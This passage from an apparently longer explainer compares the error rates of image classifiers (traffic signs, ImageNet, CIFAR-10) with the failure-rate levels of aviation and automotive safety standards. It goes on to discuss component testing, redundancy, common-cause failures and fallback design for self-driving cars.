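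Lohn reported accuracies in the upper 80s for ImageNet classifiers with one guess, and in the upper 90s with five. He matched both to level 1, the lowest level, but one-guess accuracy below 90% doesn't meet its requirement. The table applies the same limits to classifiers from earlier sections, on the assumption that each test set matches actual use.

| Classifier | Test pictures | Error rate | Highest level met |
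|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifier from the TestifAI study | German signs, unaltered | 2.4% | 1 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 11.6% | None |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison | CIFAR-10, unaltered | 6.4% | 1 |
| The same CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255 | 24.72% | None |

A better sign classifier, with 99.5% accuracy, would reach level 2. Level 4 would allow about one error in the 12,630 photographs of the German test set.

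The gap is wider for systems that run continuously, where standards count failures per hour. According to Lohn, the levels in aviation range from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion, while those for cars start at about one in a million hours. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to make at most one error in a thousand hours.

The error rate is still far above the limit when counted by whole signs instead of single frames. A car that passes 30 signs an hour and misreads 2.4% of them makes 0.72 errors an hour, which is 720,000 times the limit of one in a million per hour.

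These comparisons are only a rough guide. The levels apply to a system's functions, and Lohn points out that individual components don't each have to meet them. He also notes that some standards avoid failure rates for software. According to DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers can't quantify the likelihood of a software error as they would that of a random hardware failure. A carmaker therefore can't simply look up the accuracy its classifier needs.

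### When component tests might be enough

Test results can provide much of the evidence in a classifier's safety case if the operating conditions are narrow. Lohn considers testing conceptually simple, though possibly arduous and expensive, when engineers understand the full range of inputs. Suppose a classifier checks bottles on a production line with a fixed camera and lamp, so later bottles would probably look much like the ones tested. At ten bottles a second, the line would supply three million pictures in about 83 hours. That would be enough to support an error limit of one in a million if somebody could check the labels and the classifier made no errors.

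Narrowing the conditions a system operates in can also lower the safety level it has to meet. ISO 26262 assigns road-vehicle functions a level from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily someone can control it. Suppose missing a snowy stop sign could kill someone and no driver is available to intervene. The function needs level D if snow is common, but only level B if the maker restricts the car to places where snow is rare.

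Lohn tested five older networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, applying ten kinds of damage at ten strengths each. Accuracy mostly declined gradually instead of collapsing at some boundary. Many small obstructions, like snowflakes, did more harm than one large one covering the same area. He suggests a new kind of safety level that would set the permitted failure rate according to how far the conditions are from the training data and how often they occur. Test sets such as ImageNet-C could supply some of the error rates needed.

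But a gradual decline in average accuracy doesn't mean that accuracy declines gradually for every group of images. It is also weak evidence of how a classifier performs under attack, and limiting the classifier to narrow operating conditions doesn't prevent attacks.

The restriction also has to work. If the car must avoid snow, something has to detect snow and take over safely, so even an argument based on component tests depends on the rest of the system.

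### Designing for errors

Other engineers would start by assuming that the classifier will make mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect machine-learning model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. Lohn wants more emphasis on systems that stay reliable when their AI components fail.

Better training can't remove all of a classifier's errors, and Bensalem and colleagues call the irreducible part the Bayes error. Suppose one stop sign in 10,000 has so much snow on it that nobody could recognise it from the picture. No classifier could reliably get those signs right, so meeting a limit of one error in a million signs would require other information, such as a map.

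Redundancy can make a system more reliable than its parts. According to Lohn, the car standard allows two sufficiently independent level B components to meet level D together. If two sign readers each miss 1% of signs and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same sign once in 10,000.

But errors often have a common cause. Suppose one sign in 200 is under snow, and each reader misses 40% of those and 1% of all signs. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, both will miss about one sign in 1,160, almost nine times the rate for fully independent errors. An attacker could also make both readers fail on the same sign, since adversarial examples computed for one network often fool another.

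A system designed to tolerate errors therefore still needs stress tests, but they have to measure whether its components fail together, which accuracy figures from separate tests wouldn't show. A developer could run both readers on the same photographs of snowy signs, then compute an attack on one reader and try it on the other.

The system also needs a safe response when it detects a problem. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to an alert driver. Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to decide whether to swerve or continue even when the picture is unlike anything in its training data. The developer of such a car has to measure how well the classifier handles unusual pictures, because detecting them isn't enough.

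Component tests could reasonably provide most of the evidence in the safety case for a production line with fixed lighting. On public roads, error rates are too high and conditions too varied for component tests to do this, so a car's safety case has to depend mainly on its other sensors, monitoring and fallback.
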